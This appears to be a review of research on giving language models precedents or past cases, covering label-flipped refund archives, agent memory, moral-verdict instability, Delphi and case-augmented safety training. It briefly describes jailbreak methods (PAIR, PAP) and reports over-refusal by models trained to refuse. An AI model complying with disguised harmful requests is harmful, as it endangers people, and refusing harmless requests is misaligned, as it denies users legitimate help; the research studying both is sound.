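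Yao and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which a keyword search picked the three most similar cases from a store of all 780 near-copies. When they reversed every label in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the false labels, and its accuracy was 23.9 points lower than with correct labels. Removing a request's own near-copies from the store reduced the shift to 15.6 points. Wrong decisions in an archive can therefore lead to wrong decisions on new requests that are similar to the archived cases but aren't near-copies of them.

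Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift towards the false labels. But even with correct labels, the cases had made both less accurate than they were with no precedents, by 19.7 percentage points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. Over three runs on each of 39 requests, Opus made 23 fewer correct decisions out of 117, and Sol made 18 fewer. Both drops are larger than their margins of error.

Reversing the labels then raised Opus's accuracy by 12.0 points and left Sol's about the same. Perhaps Opus relied less on the cases because the recorded decisions contradicted the criteria, but nobody has tested this.

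### Why precedents helped in one experiment and hurt in another

These losses seem to conflict with the gains of 21 to 33 points that GPT-4 Turbo made in four of Chen and Zhang's five groups. DeepSeek's results fit those gains fairly well, since a model that follows labels benefits when most of them point to the right answer. It is harder to explain why the precedents hurt Opus and Sol.

Part of the answer may be that the precedents gave the models little new information. The past decisions that Chen and Zhang used came from the same moderators or raters whose judgments the model had to match, so they reflected norms that the guidelines left out. In the refund experiment, the human answers and the labels both came from people reading the written criteria, and every model had those criteria. Sol matched the human answer in 94.9% of its decisions without precedents, so precedents could raise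 its agreement by only about 5 points but could lower it by far more.

Clear written rules can't be the whole explanation, because in Mazzoni and Failla's tests the model Jev became more accurate when it received precedents as well as the rules. However, those precedents were real decisions, and Jev answers without reasoning.

The near-copies were also poor precedents by Chen and Zhang's definition, because Yao and colleagues created each one by changing something critical enough to make the outcome clear. A careful moderator using case law grounding might mark all six hot-water cases as "doesn't apply". The refund experiment had no such selection step, and its precedents weren't binding. A single prompt contained the rules, the request and the three cases, so the model could compare their seriousness. A real archive would contain fewer near-copies and more cases that differ in ways that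 don't matter.

The choice of requests also matters, but probably explains less. Yao and colleagues kept requests on which DeepSeek's answers varied, and answers are easiest to change in uncertain cases. Chen and Zhang's 2023 cases were also hard (copying similar cases gave poor results), but GPT-3.5 still gained more than 20 points on them.

Finally, the models differ by several generations. GPT-4 Turbo may have needed examples to understand a forum's norms, while a current model might need only the rules. Running Opus or Sol on Chen and Zhang's Reddit comments, with and without the forum's rules, would distinguish this explanation from the others.

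### How precedents can make decisions uniformly wrong

Precedents can make a model's decisions consistent without making them correct. On the hot-water request, DeepSeek split evenly between approval and denial when it had no precedents. It denied the request all six times when three precedents were labeled DENY, and approved it all six times when the same three were labeled APPROVE. Because the two sets of decisions contradict each other, one set must be wrong.

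When precedents that deserved approval carried DENY labels, DeepSeek approved only 6.4% of the time across all the requests. However the approvals were distributed among them, two of its decisions on the same request must match at least 88% of the time on average (0.064² + 0.936²). But if half of the requests deserved approval, at most 56.4% of its decisions could be correct.

Different models that share an archive won't necessarily agree more. DeepSeek, Haiku and Luna would follow a wrong label that Opus and Sol would not, so a wrong label could make the models disagree more. The facts contrast moves the models in the same direction, which could make them agree on a mistake. Yao and colleagues didn't report how often the models agreed with one another, so the size of either effect is unknown.

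Errors can also accumulate if a model adds its own decisions to the archive. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three programs built mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each program looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The more similar the tasks were, the more the new answer resembled the old one.

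| What the archive contained | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cases only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Plus all of the program's own answers | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Plus answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Plus answers checked against the correct ones | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are task success rates. Storing every answer made the first two programs worse than never adding anything, because they repeated their own mistakes. Storing only answers that passed the strict check improved all three.

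A stored conclusion can mislead even when it is based on a real event. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), models wrote a lesson after one run of a task and read it before the next. When the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was 18 points when the records didn't include whether failures were independent and 4 points when they explicitly described failures as independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were among the least affected models, although both had followed the labels on refund requests, so resistance to one kind of misleading record doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

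A forum that uses a model's removals as precedents would need to check them first, and a second model may not check them well enough. On the driving task, the archive that a language model had screened grew to more than six times its original 180 cases but produced worse results than those 180 cases alone.

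## Earlier verdicts as context and as training material in moral judgment

Few communities have written down what counts as treating a friend badly, so past cases could be especially useful for moral verdicts. Only one experiment, Chen and Zhang's 2023 test on 48 personal conflicts, seems to have directly compared rules with precedents for such verdicts. Precedents clearly helped GPT-3.5, but the crowd workers' improvement may have been due to chance. Less direct evidence comes from experiments that measured how judging one dilemma changes a person's verdict on the next, how steady models' verdicts are without precedents, or what models learn from training on verdicts or cases.

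### How one verdict changes the next

The usual test cases come from the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing the person is worse than diverting the boxcar.

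Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and the order affected all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each person judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 as neutral.

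| Case | Mean rating when judged first | Mean rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch changed the most with the order of the cases. On average, people who judged it first rated it on the good side of neutral, while people who had just judged Push or Drop rated it slightly on the bad side. When Switch came second instead of first, the share of people who gave both cases the same rating rose from 24% to 45% for Push and Switch, and from 46% to 70% for Drop and Switch.

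Expertise made no detectable difference, even among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the problem. Reflection didn't help either. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

The participants also chose between two rescue plans in a disaster, one with a certain outcome and one a gamble. When this was their first such choice, 79% of the philosophers gambled if the plans were described by how many people would die, compared with 32% if they were described by how many would be saved. Everyone then faced a similar disaster with the opposite wording, and each group's choices shifted towards its earlier ones. Carrying an answer forward in this way makes one person's two answers more alike, but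 it doesn't bring people who started with different wordings into agreement.

### When the order of cases decides the outcome

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that in earlier studies, the order of cases affects only verdicts on actions that people normally accept, and only when those actions come right after a case that people consider unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's figures roughly fit this pattern, although verdicts on Push and Drop also moved a little. Schwitzgebel (2012) suggests in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that people who have condemned the push go on to call flipping the switch similarly bad, but those who have accepted the switch don't go on to accept the push.

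In a comment on that post, Sam Rickless suggested that the first case changes what people notice about Switch. After Push, they may see an act that kills someone where they might otherwise have seen the diversion of a threat. If so, moderators face the same difficulty when they decide which features make two comments alike.

Someone could reasonably change her mind about Switch after thinking about Push. But 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the main principle at stake in it, so they can't have learned much from Push.

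A community that stores its verdicts as precedents could make such accidents permanent. Suppose it does not blame a friend who arrives on time to help with a house move, blames one who arrives an hour late, and decides each new case like the closest past one. If a friend then arrives 35 minutes late, the community blames him, because 35 is closer to 60 than to 0. When another friend arrives 25 minutes late, the closest precedent is the 35-minute case, so the community blames her too. If her case had come first, the community would have blamed neither of them, because 25 is closer to 0 than to 60, and 35 is closer to 25 than to 60.

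Everyone who follows this method agrees at every step, but two communities with the same values and the same cases could still end up with opposite verdicts on both friends. Chen and Zhang's experiments avoided this problem because participants' decisions were never added to the fixed archives. A community with a growing archive could reduce the problem by having several members judge the early cases in different random orders and storing only the verdicts that don't depend on the order.

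The trolley experiments are limited evidence about precedents, though, because the earlier verdict was the participant's own rather than a community's, and nobody had to follow it.

Earlier cases may also affect which rules people accept, but the evidence is mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The effect did not replicate in 2015, when the shares were 59% and 62%, but only 66 philosophers in that study answered under conditions close to the original ones. The choice of cases did affect philosophers' views on a different principle. After judging Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better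 than harming them less directly, compared with 22% after judging Push.

### How stable models' verdicts are without precedents

Showing that precedents make a model's moral verdicts more consistent requires knowing how consistent those verdicts are without precedents. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) supply such a baseline in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave four models 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and had them choose among five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

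The researchers first ran each post three times unchanged. Another model then rewrote the posts without changing the conflict. Some versions made small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, and others told the story from a different point of view. In a separate test, the researchers kept the posts the same but changed the prompt, either asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions.

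| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Verdict changed after small edits | After a change in point of view | With explanation first | With instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Small edits changed verdicts about as often as chance would, while changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Self-consistency can be misleading. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model across identical runs, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions appeared in a different part of the prompt.

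The figures in the last two columns are probably too high for ordinary posts. They come from 100 posts chosen so that four of the verdicts were equally common in GPT-4.1's answers. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed most often. Chen and Zhang left out conflicts of these two kinds, so the one direct test of precedents on moral verdicts covered the cases where models are already most consistent.

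Adding precedents to a prompt also changes its layout, and these results suggest that a new layout alone can change a verdict. An experiment should therefore include a control prompt that replaces each precedent with an irrelevant case, to separate the effect of the precedents from that of the layout.

Different models agreed with each other on 70.8% of the posts on average, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. Precedents could therefore improve agreement between models a lot, but could improve a single model's agreement with itself by less.

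Four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the prompt changed. All of these models are now old, but some instability remains in newer ones. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was morally worse. They used six sets of stories, each covering seven kinds of wrong, and worked out a ranking from each model's choices where one existed. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and story set, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking or whether there was one.

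This is a strict test, because a single swap in a ranking of seven counts as a change. GPT-5.2 did best, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. The researchers took each answer from the first word of the reply with reasoning turned off, so models might do better with reasoning turned on.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models produced almost the same ranking. But these averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Precedents decided by majority can similarly hide differences between judges.

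### When a verdict should change

A method should not prevent every change of verdict, because some changes in the facts matter morally. Smuggling medicine for a stranger and for one's own child may deserve different verdicts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or making the victim a relative. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

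People changed their answers too, but in response to different details. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, making the victim a relative raised rule-breaking by 12.2 points, describing suffering vividly by 10.5 and stating the benefits explicitly by 8.3. For most models, stating the benefits had the largest effect. A model could also agree with people on the original dilemmas and still not change its answers where they changed theirs. Testing precedents only on whether a model gets the original verdict right would miss this. A better test would include pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant fact, and check whether the model drops a precedent when people would.

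*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that models made the same decision in 73% to 97% of dilemmas whether or not the prompt stated the consequences.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgments

Researchers can train a model on many verdicts beforehand instead of showing it a few with each new case. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which a team led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI first described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers about everyday situations. Delphi learned to answer that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong.

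*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, compares Delphi with general-purpose models on Norm Bank judgments that were not in Delphi's training data.

| Model | Verdicts it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5% |
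| Delphi | 0.1% of the training data | 86.9% |
| Delphi | full training data | 92.8% |

Adding a few examples to the prompt closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-3 and Delphi. Some of that improvement probably came from GPT-3 learning what kind of answer was wanted. In 2021, GPT-3 without examples did worse on free-form answers than a program that always gave the most common answer, which suggests it had trouble with the task itself as well as with moral judgment.

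Delphi did fairly well when trained on just 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 1,700 judgments. Training on the rest of the 1.7 million added only about six points. The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative than it looks, because GPT-4 was given no examples. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current model would need such training.

This comparison didn't include a model given written moral rules, so it can't show that verdicts teach more than rules do. It also scores Delphi against the same pool of crowd workers who supplied its training data, who were mostly educated, white and American. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports criticism of Delphi's reliance on this narrow group, particularly because its developers had presented it as a future source of moral judgment and not just as a summary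 of what certain people think.

Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from verdicts alone passes on shared prejudices. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding moral principles by looking for patterns in people's judgments about cases. Rawls later argued that principles must also be able to correct those judgments, a method he called reflective equilibrium. On this view, a community needs both rules and cases because each can reveal mistakes in the other.

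### Training on cases instead of detailed rules

A more recent experiment did compare rules with cases in training, but on safety instead of moral verdicts. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers a request. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used two small open models from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B, to test whether cases could replace most of the rules.

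For the rules version, a model received harmful requests and detailed rules for the relevant type of harm, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers trained it on about 500 of these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to reason that way without them. For the cases version, they replaced the detailed rules with a short, general one and a few illustrative cases. They trained a third version simply to refuse.

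The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. PAIR and PAP are methods of disguising a request. PAIR rewrites it repeatedly until the model complies, and PAP misrepresents its purpose.

| Training | LLaMA, undisguised | LLaMA, PAIR | LLaMA, PAP | Deepthought, undisguised | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
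| Plain refusals | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Short rule and cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| Full method (CADA) | 0.2% | 20.4% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

The cases version complied less often than the rules version in every column, but the gap for Deepthought under PAIR is 1.3 points, close to the variation of about a point between repeated runs of the cases version. Models that learned plain refusals complied even less often in several columns, but they also refused many harmless requests.

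Jin and colleagues measured this over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to eliminate jobs at a company. The cases version refused fewer of them than the rules version and gave more helpful answers. It still answered slightly fewer than the untrained models, 85.2% compared with 88.0% for LLaMA and 86.6% compared with 88.8% for Deepthought.

The full method, *case-augmented deliberative alignment* (CADA), was meant to fix this. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Complying with a harmful request scores −1, refusing without reasons scores 0 and refusing with reasons scores 1. Because all the training requests are harmful, a model could learn to refuse everything, so a further penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The models trained with CADA answered 89.1% and 91.2% of the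 harmless requests, slightly more than the untrained models, and their scores on mathematics and general knowledge were almost unchanged.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the cases. The cases version also had much shorter rules, and no version had the short rules without cases. The cases may have helped, or the long rules may have done harm, as the researchers suggest, by drawing the model's attention to the listed dangers and away from others. The researchers also didn't train a model on detailed rules with reinforcement learning, so CADA's lead over the rules version could come partly from the training method.

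With the same material in the prompt and no training, cases worked better than detailed rules for all three models tested this way, but either could make a model less safe than giving it no guidance. LLaMA-3-8B complied with 44.4% of PAIR requests without guidance, 72.2% with cases and 78.3% with rules.

All these figures measure safe and helpful behaviour, not whether two models, or two runs of one model, decide the same request alike. The trained models also don't look up precedents when they answer, so the experiment tests cases as training material rather than as a way to decide a particular dispute.

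### A proposal for building precedents

Forums already have archives of decisions, but many areas where people ask chatbots for advice have none. In *Case Repositories*, Chen, Zhang, Feng and colleagues proposed a way to build one, using legal advice as the example. They started with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal help. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data.

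In August 2023, 20 legal experts took part in six online workshops, where they discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts this depended on. For the game company, the relevant facts included whether any players were minors and what data the company collected. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the questions, changing one such fact at a time. In the last step, members of the public would rate five kinds of response to each question, from a refusal to a detailed answer with specific facts, and correct unrealistic cases.

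The workshops address a weakness of retrieval by overall similarity by having experts say in advance which differences matter. But the generated cases would resemble the near-copies in the refund experiment, whose facts pushed models towards the opposite decision. Feng and colleagues also suggest that questions on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. Leaving these questions out would make the archive's decisions clearer, but fewer would be near the borderline, where people most need guidance.

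The workshops show that experts can name relevant facts, and the examples show that GPT-4 can write variations on them. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the finished precedents would make people agree more or change a model's answers. They also left for later work the question of whether different models behave consistently when they use the same repository.
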